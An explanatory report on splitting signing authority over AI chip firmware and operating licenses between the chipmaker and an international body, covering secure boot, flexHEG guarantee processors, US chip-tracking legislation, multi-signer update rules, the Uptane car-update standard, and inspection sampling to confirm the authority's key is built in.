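# Splitting signing authority over AI chips between the chipmaker and an international body

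## Signed firmware, licenses and the case for a second signer

An AI chip is a processor built for the large volumes of arithmetic that artificial intelligence systems need. It runs low-level control software, called firmware, and accepts only firmware that carries a valid digital signature. Today only the company that designs the chip (the chipmaker) signs the firmware. Some proposals for international control of AI would give part of this power to a body acting for many states (the authority). In one version, the authority also signs the firmware, and the chip accepts only firmware with both signatures. In another, the chipmaker alone signs the firmware, and the authority signs the usage rules or time-limited licenses that the chip needs to keep working. No international body is publicly known to hold either kind of signing key.

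### How a chip decides what to run

Firmware sets a chip's clock speed and power draw, loads work onto its arithmetic units and manages its links to other chips. Chipmakers need to change firmware after a chip leaves the factory, for instance to fix bugs, so the chip needs a test to distinguish the chipmaker's firmware from anyone else's. The test uses two pieces of cryptography.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, typically 256 or 384 bits. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different number. For the functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the file.

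A digital signature ties that hash to a particular signer, who has two mathematically linked keys. The signer uses the private key, which is kept secret, to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone can use the public key to check whether a signature matches a hash. If m is the file and H(m) its hash, the signer computes s = Sign(private key, H(m)), and the checker computes Verify(public key, H(m), s), which returns yes or no. A yes means that someone with the private key approved exactly these bits, but the code may still contain bugs or be designed to deceive.

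The check has to start from something that no one can rewrite. When the power comes on, a chip first runs its boot ROM, a small program fixed in the silicon. The chip also has fuses, which are memory bits that the factory can write once and nobody can reset. The chipmaker stores its public key, V, or a hash of V to save space, in the ROM or the fuses. This stored value is the root key. In secure boot, the boot ROM uses the root key to check the first piece of firmware, which then checks the next piece, and so on until the chip is running.

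Suppose a chip is about to start version 7 of its firmware. The firmware file, or image, comes with the public key V and a signature. The boot ROM hashes the key and confirms that the result matches the value in the fuses. It then hashes the image, uses V to verify the signature, and starts the firmware. If the operator, the company that owns or runs the chip, edits one instruction to remove a power limit, the hash changes, the old signature no longer matches, and the boot ROM rejects the image. The operator can sign the edited image with a new pair of keys, but the new public key does not match the fuses, so the chip still rejects the image. Without the private key that pairs with V, the operator would have to attack the hardware or find a bug in the checking code.

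Secure boot alone gives an outsider no information, but many chips can also produce an attestation, a report on the chip's identity, firmware and settings. The chip signs the report with its own private key, and a remote party can compare the firmware hash in it with the hash of version 7.

Much of this technology is already in use. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank CNAS, notes that on-chip mechanisms keep unauthorized applications off the iPhone, and that Google uses them to check remotely that chips in its data centers have not been compromised.

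The same mathematics works for smaller files. A policy file holds signed settings for what a chip may do, such as a ceiling on its speed, and is separate from the firmware that enforces them. A license is a signed message that lets one chip run for a set time or a set amount of work. The firmware checks both, so whoever controls the firmware also influences what the policy or license achieves.

### Why one signer is a problem for an agreement between states

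Suppose a treaty forbids any training run above 10^26 operations without a license. The chip enforces this rule through firmware that counts operations and compares the count with a limit. A programmer had to decide which operations count, whether a run that pauses for a week is one run or two, and how to add up the counts of ten thousand chips working together. If the chipmaker then releases an update that no longer counts arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, any developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic can go past the limit, even though the treaty text hasn't changed and the signature on the update is valid.

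A chipmaker is subject to the law of one state, which can give it orders whether or not it wants to follow them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is American. Its chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Companies ordinarily promise this to their own governments, but for any other party to a treaty, it means that the rules on the chip last only as long as U.S. policy does.

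A sole signer could also approve firmware that slows or stops chips in one particular country, and the owners there would have no technical way to object. Suspicion of US chip policy is already high. In July 2026, China attacked a move to put three export-control measures into the annual US defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That dispute was about sales, not signing keys, but a state that distrusts US sales rules is unlikely to trust the same government with the firmware.

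Attestation partly addresses this problem. If the other parties know the hash of the agreed firmware, they can tell from a chip's reports that it is running different code. But they find out only after the update, and only if the operator passes on the reports. Requiring a second signature prevents the chip from starting new firmware until the second signer has approved it.

The case for a second signer depends on an international agreement whose parties do not trust one another's companies. A government that only wants to enforce its own export controls through its own chipmaker needs one signer, and a foreign partner with a veto would just get in the way. Even under such an agreement, the second signer could refuse or delay good updates as well as bad ones.

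### Where the idea comes from

The CNAS report, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security in Washington, proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating license. The report's main concern was national, and the near-term use was US export control. Later in the plan, chips with these features might also make international agreements easier to verify.

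CNAS wrote little about who would sign. It described the license as a key that the chip receives periodically from "the manufacturer (or a regulator)". A regulator that issues license keys while the manufacturer signs the firmware is a kind of second signer. CNAS found many of the necessary hardware features in chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, but warned that the makers had not typically designed them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to close that gap.

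*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo of August 2024, moved the idea to the international level. It described a separate secure processor that would sit beside the main AI chip inside a tamper-detecting case and check each computation against a set of rules. The rules would come from "a multilateral decision-making process" and reach the chip as certified firmware. The memo suggested sending updates as periodic broadcasts using multisignature, in which a message is valid only when several keyholders have signed it. Possible rules ranged from caps on the size of training runs to a requirement that model weights stay encrypted except on approved devices.

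The memo's reasoning also answers those who think that attestation is enough. Law usually works through penalties after the fact, and the memo argued that such penalties may be useless if the violation has led to a catastrophe. On this view, states need confidence that "no player has the technical option of unilaterally violating any such rules". A chipmaker that signs alone has that option, and so does the government with authority over it. The argument is weaker for rules whose breach does limited damage. Detection followed by sanctions might be enough for those, as it is in much of arms control.

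Three longer flexHEG reports followed in 2025, commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. The third, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), deals with international security and describes the body that would have to run such a system. The body would standardize a design and build international trust in it, perhaps beginning with a "better-than-nothing" interim standard made from existing technology. It would oversee production so that new devices leave the factory correctly configured. It would also keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers, and decide which chips are powerful enough to matter. National intelligence agencies would look for cheating and would probably report it to the body, much as they do now with nuclear weapons technology.

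This institution has a larger role than the one in the memo, where the hope was that on-device checks would remove the need for central chip registries and even human inspections. Eight months later, the registry was one of the body's main tasks. The change seems right, because a signature check controls only the chips that contain it, not those made or stockpiled without it.

Aarne and Petrie also consider blocs of countries that cannot agree to trust any one design. Each of two blocs could build its own security processor to a common specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Putting two signing keys on one chip is a cheaper version of this arrangement, since it duplicates the approval but not the hardware. Aarne and Petrie doubt that one bloc could simply supply the security processor for the other bloc's chips, because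 a deliberate flaw in the license mechanism might let the supplier restrict those chips in unexpected ways. The same concern applies to a chipmaker that holds the only key.

The authority could make decisions by consensus among designated approvers or by supermajority, options discussed in the third report's appendix on updatable rules. The chip works the same way under either rule, because its boot ROM or firmware checks only whether a signature matches the authority's key. Cryptographers can also build the voting rule into the key by splitting the private half into shares, so that, for example, any seven of ten members can together produce one ordinary signature. If one member dominated the authority, the problem of the single signer would return, and no check on the chip would reveal it.

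### US law and Nvidia's location checks in December 2026

Actual policy has focused more narrowly on locating chips. The main bill is the Chip Security Act, which eight US House members from both parties introduced on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It responds to reports that smugglers were getting export-controlled chips into China.

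The act's terms have changed between drafts. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, describes a requirement for location verification within 180 days, followed by a study of whether further security mechanisms are feasible. An August 2025 amendment text on the website of the House Rules Committee (2025) gave the Commerce Department a year to require "a chip security mechanism that permits location verification" on covered chips before export. That mechanism need not be built into the chip. As drafted, the act would accept facility inspections, companies' own statements or a signal from the chip when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

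The act is close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders agreed to fold it into the annual defense bill with two other export-control measures, and Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on December 3. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, adds that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text, so the wording of the location duty may change again.

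Nvidia has acted before the law required it to. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. On November 30, 2026 it made the software compulsory for neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Nvidia is thus setting a condition on foreign operators, with its own government as the auditor.

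Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private talks, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". The magazine published his account on November 12. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster conceded that Nvidia's people "never put anything in writing", and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

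Foster's account is plausible, though it is one politician's recollection and he is trying to pass a bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which argues for the act, quotes Nvidia as having already called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and points to working prototypes on the company's H100 chips. But Foster's account covers only location reporting, which is a much smaller job than building another party's root key into the silicon.

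The Chip Security Act is a national measure and the Fleet Intelligence requirement is a company's own policy. Neither gives an international body a key or a say in what firmware a chip accepts. Foster wants to go further in the new year with a bill requiring a license to operate an advanced AI chip. The system would verify the license before the chip could connect. This is close to the operating license in the CNAS report, and Nvidia is likely to object, as it has publicly objected to kill switches. As Foster has described it so far, the license would also fall under one country's law.

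## Four ways to divide what each party signs

The operating license that Foster wants would come from one government, but a chip could check a license from an international body in the same way. Licensing is the fastest way to give the authority a key, and it leaves the chipmaker with the most control. The authority could instead countersign the firmware, govern a separate processor that can halt the AI chip, or hold a key that the factory builds into thousands of the chip's own circuits. It matters a lot where the authority's public key, A, is stored, because anyone who can replace that key can give the authority's signing power to someone else.

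### Licenses that the firmware checks

In the simplest arrangement, the chipmaker signs all the firmware and the authority signs only licenses. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version for US export controls. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware file, so the chipmaker's signature protects the key from tampering by anyone except the chipmaker.

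If the authority stops issuing licenses, each chip halts once it has used up its current allowance. If the chipmaker stops signing firmware, the installed version keeps running and accepting licenses, but nobody can fix its bugs. The chipmaker can also sign a new version that omits the license check or replaces key A with a different key, and the authority has no technical means of blocking it.

The advantage is speed. Petrie thought that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version about six months, and that chips already in use could have the mechanism within a year. He thought the job was probably simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, which had to distinguish one kind of workload from another. All of this assumes that the chipmaker is willing, since no one else can sign the update.

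Petrie also suggested requiring several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, to sign each license, so that a thief with one stolen key could not forge licenses. States could use the same feature to share control over licensing, but the chipmaker would still control the firmware.

### Two signatures on every image

With joint signing, the boot ROM holds two root keys, the chipmaker's (V) and the authority's (A), and starts a firmware image only if it has valid signatures from both. The chipmaker cannot remove the license check, or any other rule, without the authority's agreement. Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-center chips, already checks two signatures, though neither signer is an international body.

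Each party can block a new version, but neither can stop a chip that is running an approved one. Suppose the authority countersigns version 8 and later finds a loophole in the code that counts operations. It can refuse to sign anything further, but version 8 keeps running, and the chipmaker may be slow to write a fix. To stop the chip, the authority would also need to issue licenses. Joint signing makes those licenses much more dependable because both parties must approve any change to the code that checks them.

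"Every image" may cover a lot of code. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that several components of an AI chip typically have their own firmware, and that some come from other manufacturers. The authority would have to either review routine fixes to networking and power management along with the few changes that matter to a treaty, or agree with the chipmaker on which images to exempt.

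An update cannot add a second signature check to a boot ROM that checks only one. The chipmaker could put the check in the first piece of firmware instead, but it alone signs that firmware and could later remove the check. For built-in flexHEG hardware, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to become too old for frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding a second signature check is a smaller change than adding flexHEG hardware, so the design stage might be short, but the wait for old chips to become obsolete would be the same.

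### A separate guarantee processor

The guarantee processor is the separate rule-checking processor that the 2024 flexHEG memo proposed, and Petrie and Aarne develop its design in detail. The chipmaker alone still signs the main chip's firmware. The authority signs the firmware of the guarantee processor, which stores A.

In the strongest version, called an interlock, the guarantee processor controls the only path by which data and instructions reach the main chip, and can halt the chip by closing that path. The authority then has much less need to trust the chipmaker's firmware, or even to know how the main chip works. A tamper-resistant enclosure around both parts makes it hard for the operator to wire around the interlock. The guarantee processor doesn't need much computing power. With about 1/192 as much as an Nvidia Blackwell chip, it could recheck the work of one of that chip's 192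 main computing units. Its designers could publish its full design for inspection without revealing the chipmaker's trade secrets.

The interlock would encrypt data that leaves the enclosure, and the computing power this takes depends on where the interlock is placed. For an Nvidia H100, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power for traffic to the wider network, 3% for the fast links between neighboring chips and 11% for all traffic to memory.

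If the chipmaker refuses to sign, the main chip's firmware goes out of date while the guarantee processor keeps working. If the authority refuses, the existing rules stay in force, and the chip halts only if the guarantee processor also requires a current license. The authority cannot veto the main chip's firmware.

Petrie and Aarne favor putting the interlock in the network card that links a server to the rest of the data center, because this avoids waiting for new chips. Amazon already uses its own network cards in Nvidia's 72-chip racks. But the chips in such a rack exchange data over separate Nvidia links that bypass the card. An interlock there could break up a training run that spans many racks, but it probably could not stop a single rack from working on its own. Putting the interlock inside the chip package would close this gap, but it would require a new design and the chipmaker's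 help.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing the processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and think a basic tamper-evident enclosure could be in use within one to three years. They aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unlikely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and placed on-chip metering, including the guarantee processor, in the class that "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without a working prototype. This is slightly harsh, as Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use, though it is still far from being able to halt the chip.

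### A key wired into the chip's circuits

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, each with A in its wiring and each able to block an essential operation. The chipmaker still signs all the firmware, and the authority signs licenses. Unlike in firmware licensing, the circuits check the licenses themselves, so no update can remove the check. If the authority withholds licenses, the circuits run out of allowance and the chip stops working. If the chipmaker refuses to sign, only updates are affected.

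Ten thousand of these circuits would take up only about 0.5% of an H100's area. But the chipmaker has to design them into a new chip, and A can't be changed once the chip is made. If the authority lost its private key, or the treaty parties replaced the authority with another body, existing chips would still accept only signatures made with the old key. Drawing on the CNAS estimates, Ansari allows 18 months to four years to develop hardware of this kind and four more years for it to spread widely enough.

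### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Speed of deployment | Hardware change | What the chipmaker can veto | What the authority can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses checked by firmware | Within about a year, by update | None, if the chip has secure boot, rollback protection and secure memory | All firmware changes | Continued use, as long as the chipmaker leaves the check in place |
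| Joint signing of all firmware | About 4 to 8 years, perhaps less | Second root key and second check in the boot ROM | All new firmware | All new firmware, but not continued use of approved versions |
| Guarantee processor | One to three years at best for a retrofit, about 4 to 8 if built in | Extra or replacement component, plus an enclosure | New firmware for the main chip | Changes to the rules, and continued use if the processor requires licenses |
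| Key wired into many circuits | About 5.5 to 8 years | New chip design | All new firmware | Continued use |

Only firmware licensing could be ready soon after a treaty, but it is also the easiest arrangement for the chipmaker to undo. Petrie recommends starting with firmware and moving to stronger hardware later, keeping the same license format and approval process throughout. States that did this would depend on the good faith of the chipmaker and its government until the new chips had replaced the old ones.

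### The flexHEG update rule

The authority may have many member states, and other parties may want keys too, so the device needs a rule for how many signatures are enough. Petrie and Aarne propose a k-of-n rule, under which the device holds a list of n authorized signers and accepts an update once at least k of them have signed it. They wrote the rule for the guarantee processor, but a boot ROM could apply it to any firmware. Their pseudocode has these steps:

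1. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the firmware file.
2. Take the next signature and look up its signer. Skip it if the signer is not on the list or already has a valid signature in the count.
3. Check the signature against the hash and the signer's public key. If it is valid, add the signer to the count.
4. Accept the update when the count reaches k. Reject it if the signatures run out first.

Skipping repeats stops a party from reaching k by signing several times, but it does not help if one party controls two names on the list. Two companies that take orders from the same government count as two signers, so the rule depends on listing signers that are independent of each other.

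Petrie and Aarne would require more signatures for some kinds of update than for others. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a number in a settings file, provided the new value stayed within a set range. With nine signers, for example, five might be able to set the limit on unlicensed training runs anywhere from 10^25 to 10^27 operations, but changing the code that counts the operations would take seven. This spares the signers a full review each time they adjust a number.

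An update can also change the rule for later updates by adding signers, removing them or altering k. States will need this option when a new member joins or a signer loses a key. It is also the easiest way to remove an opponent, since any seven of nine signers who can rewrite the list can drop the other two. To permanently rule out some kinds of update, the designers would have to put the limit in logic that no update can modify. Petrie and Aarne warn that any security flaw in such fixed logic would be very hard to repair.

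### "Both must sign" and "any two may sign"

A k-of-n rule treats all signers alike, so it cannot give a veto to only one of them. Suppose a chip has three authorized signers: the chipmaker (V), the authority (A) and an independent testing laboratory (L). Under a two-of-three rule, the chip accepts signatures from V and A, V and L, or A and L.

The chipmaker signs and submits an update that no longer counts 8-bit arithmetic. The authority refuses to sign, but the laboratory, which tests whether firmware is stable, finds no fault and signs. If any two of the three signatures are enough, the chip accepts the update without the authority. Under the same rule, the authority and the laboratory could push through firmware that the chipmaker had never approved. If the chipmaker and the authority must both sign, the chip rejects the update, because the laboratory's signature cannot replace the authority's.

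If an update needs k of n signatures and one signer refuses, the other n − 1 can still pass it whenever n − 1 ≥ k. A single signer therefore has a veto only if k = n, in which case every signer has one, including the laboratory.

The chip can give a veto to V and A alone by running the check twice. The first check uses a list that contains only V, with k = 1. The second uses a list of the authority's members, with k set to, say, 7 if there are ten members. The chip accepts the update only if both checks succeed. Petrie and Aarne's design allows for rules like this.

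Losing a key is more serious under the stricter rule. A two-of-three chip can still receive updates after any one signer loses its key. If both V and A must sign and either key is lost, the chip can never accept new firmware. Dividing the authority's side among ten members reduces this risk on that side, and the chipmaker could divide its own key among several offices.

### Uptane, a two-signer system for cars

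Uptane, an open standard for updating the software in cars and other ground vehicles, already uses a "both must agree" rule. *Artemis* (Moore, Kuppusamy and Cappos, 2023) reports that Uptane secures updates for millions of vehicles. A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, that run parts such as the brakes and airbags. Uptane divides the signing of their software between two servers, called repositories.

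The Image repository holds the software files and signed statements of each file's name, size and hash. People run it, and they should keep its most important keys offline. The Director repository is mostly automated. It looks up each vehicle in an inventory, selects the file each unit should install and signs the instruction with a key that stays online.

An update begins when the car sends the Director a signed list of its current software. The Director replies with signed instructions. A unit that performs full verification then finds the Image repository's statement about the same file and compares it with the instructions. The size and hashes must match, and so must the hardware type and release number if the carmaker includes them. Finally, the unit hashes the file and installs it only if every check succeeds.

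An attacker who takes over the Director can hold back updates or send a car genuine files that do not work together. The attacker cannot make a fully verifying unit run new malicious code, because the Image repository has not signed it. Some weaker units do only partial verification, checking just the Director's signature. An attacker with the Director's key and access to the car's internal network can install anything on these units.

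An attacker who controls only the Image repository can sign a malicious file, but a fully verifying unit will not install it unless the Director lists the same hash. The standard accordingly assumes that an attacker might control either repository but not both. However, Uptane's deployment guide warns that attackers in the Image repository could tamper with files undetected and run software of their choice. The likely reason is that if the Director's operators copy a new file's hash from a corrupted Image repository, both repositories will sign the malicious file. An authority that countersigned whatever hash the chipmaker sent would have the same weakness. To avoid it, the authority would have to examine the code and compute the hash itself.

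A published standard for two signers can still have design mistakes. In *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) used automated proof tools to search version 2.1 of the Uptane standard for flaws. They rediscovered five known attacks and found six new vulnerabilities, which the standards body confirmed. Attackers could use the new vulnerabilities to block updates or make vehicles install the wrong updates. The analysis focused on units that do only partial verification, so it is weaker evidence about units that check both repositories.

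The car system resembles the one for AI chips except in who holds the keys. The carmaker sets up both repositories and keeps the main keys for both, although suppliers may sign their own files. This protects the carmaker and its customers against thieves. The authority's key is there to restrain the chipmaker, but the car system doesn't restrain the carmaker, which can provide both signatures itself.

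Uptane also doesn't cover physical tampering with the units or malicious code inside a properly signed file, which are two of the main dangers for a treaty on AI chips. The operator has the chips in its own building and may be working for a state that wants the limits gone, and a chipmaker could hide a loophole in an otherwise ordinary update. Recovering from a serious key theft would also be harder. Uptane's guide recommends updating the affected vehicles by hand, for instance at a dealership, but the equivalent for AI chips would be to let foreign inspectors into the data center.

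## Confirming that the chipmaker built in the authority's root key

The chipmaker, or a factory working for it, builds the authority's public key, A, into each chip. Because the key is meant to restrain the chipmaker, the other parties to a treaty would want evidence that the real A is there and that no other key or shortcut works in its place. A simple test can show that a chip contains A, but ruling out other keys and shortcuts takes design reviews, observers in factories and the destruction of some chips to examine them under a microscope.

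### The key's path to the chip

The authority generates its key pair on its own secure hardware and sends the public key to the chipmaker. Copying this key does no harm, but if someone replaces it with their own, every chip will accept that person's signatures and reject the authority's. An official of the authority could do this as easily as an employee of the chipmaker. The swap is easy to detect if the authority publishes a hash of its public key, and each member state and the chipmaker's engineers check their copies against it.

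The chipmaker's engineers describe the chip in a hardware description language, which resembles a programming language. Design tools turn the description into a list of connected logic gates and then into a layout, a drawing of every shape on every layer of the chip. If the key is to be fixed in the silicon, it appears in the description as a constant that an inspector can read. An engineer, a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks or a corrupted design tool could change the constant later. A cleverer attacker would leave the constant unchanged and add a few gates that make the chip accept a second key.

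To catch such changes, inspectors have to show that the layout matches the description. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could work backward from the layout to the circuit, or rerun the design tools and compare the results. Rerunning the tools for a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and they may not produce the same layout twice. The paper lists this matching problem among the open research challenges.

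The chipmaker then sends the layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry turns it into photomasks, the stencils through which light prints each layer. Someone who intercepts the files or works at the foundry could alter the key or the circuit. Inspectors can compare hashes to confirm that the foundry received the approved file, but they would have to examine the masks or the finished chips to see what it printed.

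A crowded layout doesn't keep attackers out either. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, worked on layouts for a 7-nanometer manufacturing process and tried to leave no openings for malicious circuits. Three attackers still found exploitable weaknesses, even in highly optimized layouts.

If the key's hash goes into fuses instead, a programming station writes it into each chip after manufacture. Whoever runs the station, or the server that feeds it, could write A's hash into 99,000 chips and B's into 1,000. Reading the value back from every chip would reveal this if the read-out circuit works as designed.

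At final test, inspectors can also check that the chip requires both signatures. They load firmware with valid signatures from both parties and confirm that it starts. Then they load the same firmware with only the chipmaker's signature, or with a signature from an unrelated key in place of the authority's, and confirm that the chip rejects it. This test does no damage, so inspectors could run it on every chip. It cannot rule out a hidden second key, because nobody can try every possible key.

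An attacker could swap genuine chips for altered ones during shipment. If the authority has recorded each chip's digital identity at final test, the operator can check it on arrival. A substitute will fail this check unless the attacker has also copied the original chip's private key.

### Mask ROM or fuses

A photomask determines the contents of mask ROM, so every chip made from the same mask holds the same key. This makes inspection much easier, because a correct reading of one chip holds for all the others from that mask. To give some chips a different key, the chipmaker would need a second mask and a secret production run. Fuses are programmed separately on each chip, so even a thousand correct readings would not establish what the next chip contains.

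Petrie chose hardwired keys for his embedded off-switches because, if the factory wrote the keys into antifuses (a type of write-once memory) after manufacture, someone could set them wrongly, by accident or on purpose. The drawback is that nobody can replace a compromised hardwired key, so a thief who obtains it can sign valid licenses for those chips as long as they last. Petrie would share control of the key among several parties, and would limit the damage from a theft by giving different batches of chips different keys. With mask ROM, each new batch key requires changing at least one mask.

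Baker and colleagues put more weight on being able to revoke keys. They think secure revocation is probably necessary to deal with a chip designer that abuses its usual authority to sign updates. Revocation would also stop a stolen key from becoming a permanent weakness.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open-source security block, already checks two signatures, and its specification lets both signers change keys. The factory writes hashes of the chipmaker's keys into fuses, and if one key is compromised, the chipmaker can revoke it and move to the next. The second signer is the chip's owner, typically a cloud company. The owner's hash covers a list of keys, so the owner can also switch between them.

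The two approaches can be combined. A chip could have four authority keys in mask ROM and four fuses, each able to cancel one key. Burning a fuse could remove a key but never add one, so inspectors who had read the mask ROM would know every authority key the chip could ever accept. The spares would eventually run out, and anyone able to burn all four fuses could cut the authority off from the chip. This still looks better for a treaty than a single hardwired key, because the chips may run for years and a key could well be stolen in that time.

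### What a chip's own report proves

Opening chips is slow and destroys them, so having each chip report which key it contains would be convenient. Caliptra does this through a chain of certificates, which are signed statements about who holds a key. Every chip has a secret random number and uses it to calculate a private key that serves as its permanent identity. During manufacture, the chipmaker's certificate authority signs a certificate for the matching public key.

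When the chip starts, its boot ROM issues another certificate containing a hash of several settings. These include the hashes of the chipmaker's and owner's keys, whether the owner's hash is in the fuses, and whether outsiders can use the chip's debugging port. If the authority took the owner's place, an outsider who knew the expected values could calculate the same hash and compare it with the one in the certificate. The fuse setting matters because, if the owner's hash isn't in the fuses, Caliptra reads the owner's key from the firmware file at each cold start, so anyone could supply their own key.

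A match proves that a device holding the certified private key signed a report listing A. To conclude that a chip enforces A, the outsider also has to assume that the device is a real chip and that its circuits follow the published design. If the chipmaker issues the certificates, the outsider has to trust the chipmaker on both points.

Suppose the chipmaker wants to hide 5,000 chips that check B. It generates 5,000 key pairs on an ordinary computer, signs a certificate for each, and uses them to sign reports that list A. An outsider who follows the signatures up to the chipmaker's certificate authority will find them all valid. This check is circular because it relies on the chipmaker's own certificates to test the chipmaker's honesty. CHIPS Alliance warns of a similar attack on version 1.0 of Caliptra, in which someone in the supply chain could impersonate a chip by sending their own certificate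 request to the chipmaker's certificate authority. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of these requests.

The authority can avoid relying on the chipmaker's certificates by certifying the chips itself. Caliptra lets an owner's certificate authority endorse a chip's permanent identity, a renewable identity derived from it, or a further identity tied to the firmware, and the specification leaves the procedure to the owner. Under a treaty, the authority's staff could connect to each chip at final test, have it sign a fresh random number, and issue a certificate for the public key that verifies the signature. Outsiders would then ignore reports signed with any key that lacks the authority's certificate, including the 5,000 keys that the chipmaker made up.

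The chipmaker might still be able to copy a chip's identity. Caliptra allows three ways of creating the chip's secret number. The chip can generate it, an outside machine can generate it and write it into the chip, or the chip can combine its own random number with an outside one. If an outside machine supplies the whole number, anyone who keeps a copy and can undo the chip's scrambling can calculate the private key.

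As a safeguard, each chip has two 16-byte, write-once slots for new random data. Once the owner fills a slot and resets the chip, the chip gets a new renewable identity that an attacker with only the old secret cannot calculate. The authority's staff could fill one slot and certify the resulting identity. They should do this with the chip in front of them, because an attacker who has the old secret could otherwise register a forged identity over the network.

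Even if the authority has certified a chip's identity in person, it cannot tell from that identity what is inside the chip. An altered boot ROM could report key A while checking signatures against key B. Baker and colleagues describe the same weakness in firmware, which measures itself as the chip starts, so altered firmware can conceal the changes. They also warn that an open-source security module might be a decoy, present on the chip but not connected to the functions it is supposed to control.

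### Oversight of production

Inspectors therefore need to watch the chips being made. Aarne and Petrie propose an oversight system, mainly for guarantee processors. An international body would run it, or the main member states would each run their own, or both. Foundry machines could be locked to the approved design, so that making anything else would require permission from the body's representative. Cameras would cover every facility, and each major bloc could keep one observer on site at all times. Staff would undergo background checks for links to intelligence agencies.

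A party other than the manufacturer would test every finished chip. The body would assign chips to test sites at random to keep a corrupt factory from steering altered chips to a corrupt tester. It would also randomize which devices each customer receives, so a buyer who had arranged for a bad batch could not count on getting it. About one finished device in a thousand would go through much harder tests, including deliberate tampering to see whether the device disables itself. The body would image some of these devices in fine detail and compare the images with the design.

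Aarne and Petrie would publish the whole procedure and pay groups, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat it. They argue that secrecy would help little, since the most likely attackers are member states that already know how the system works. They think even an imperfect version would probably leave production harder to attack than other parts of the system.

That seems right for a small conspiracy, which would have to get past several independent barriers. It is less convincing if the foundry's host government is behind the fraud, because that government may have power over the staff, the cameras and the local test sites at once. Testing chips abroad and letting several states draw their own samples would help.

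*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of inspecting and monitoring chip factories as high, with preparation taking less than a year. It also calls for inspectors to evaluate the chip designs and repeat their tests at several stages of development. Without this design review, factory oversight would show only that the foundry followed the chipmaker's design, and would miss a second key included in that design.

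### How many chips to inspect

Most detailed imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. They have to choose it at random after the factory has finished the chips, because a factory that knew in advance which chips they would open could make those honestly and alter the rest. Cryptographers call this approach cut-and-choose. One party makes many copies, and the other decides which to open and which to use. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends combining cut-and-choose with destructive imaging.

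Let p be the share of chips that inspectors sample, d the chance that they recognize a bad chip when they examine it, and n the number of bad chips. Each bad chip is caught with probability pd and escapes with probability 1 − pd. If the chips escape independently of one another, all n get through with probability (1 − pd)^n. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − pd)^n

If inspectors sample one chip in a thousand, inspection is perfect and 1,000 chips are bad, then P = 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Aarne and Petrie give the same figure, but in a footnote they mislabel the formula as the probability that the sample contains no bad chips. If only 100 chips were bad, inspectors would need to sample about 3% of production to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

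| Bad chips (n) | 0.1% sampled, d = 1 | 0.1% sampled, d = 0.5 | 3% sampled, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

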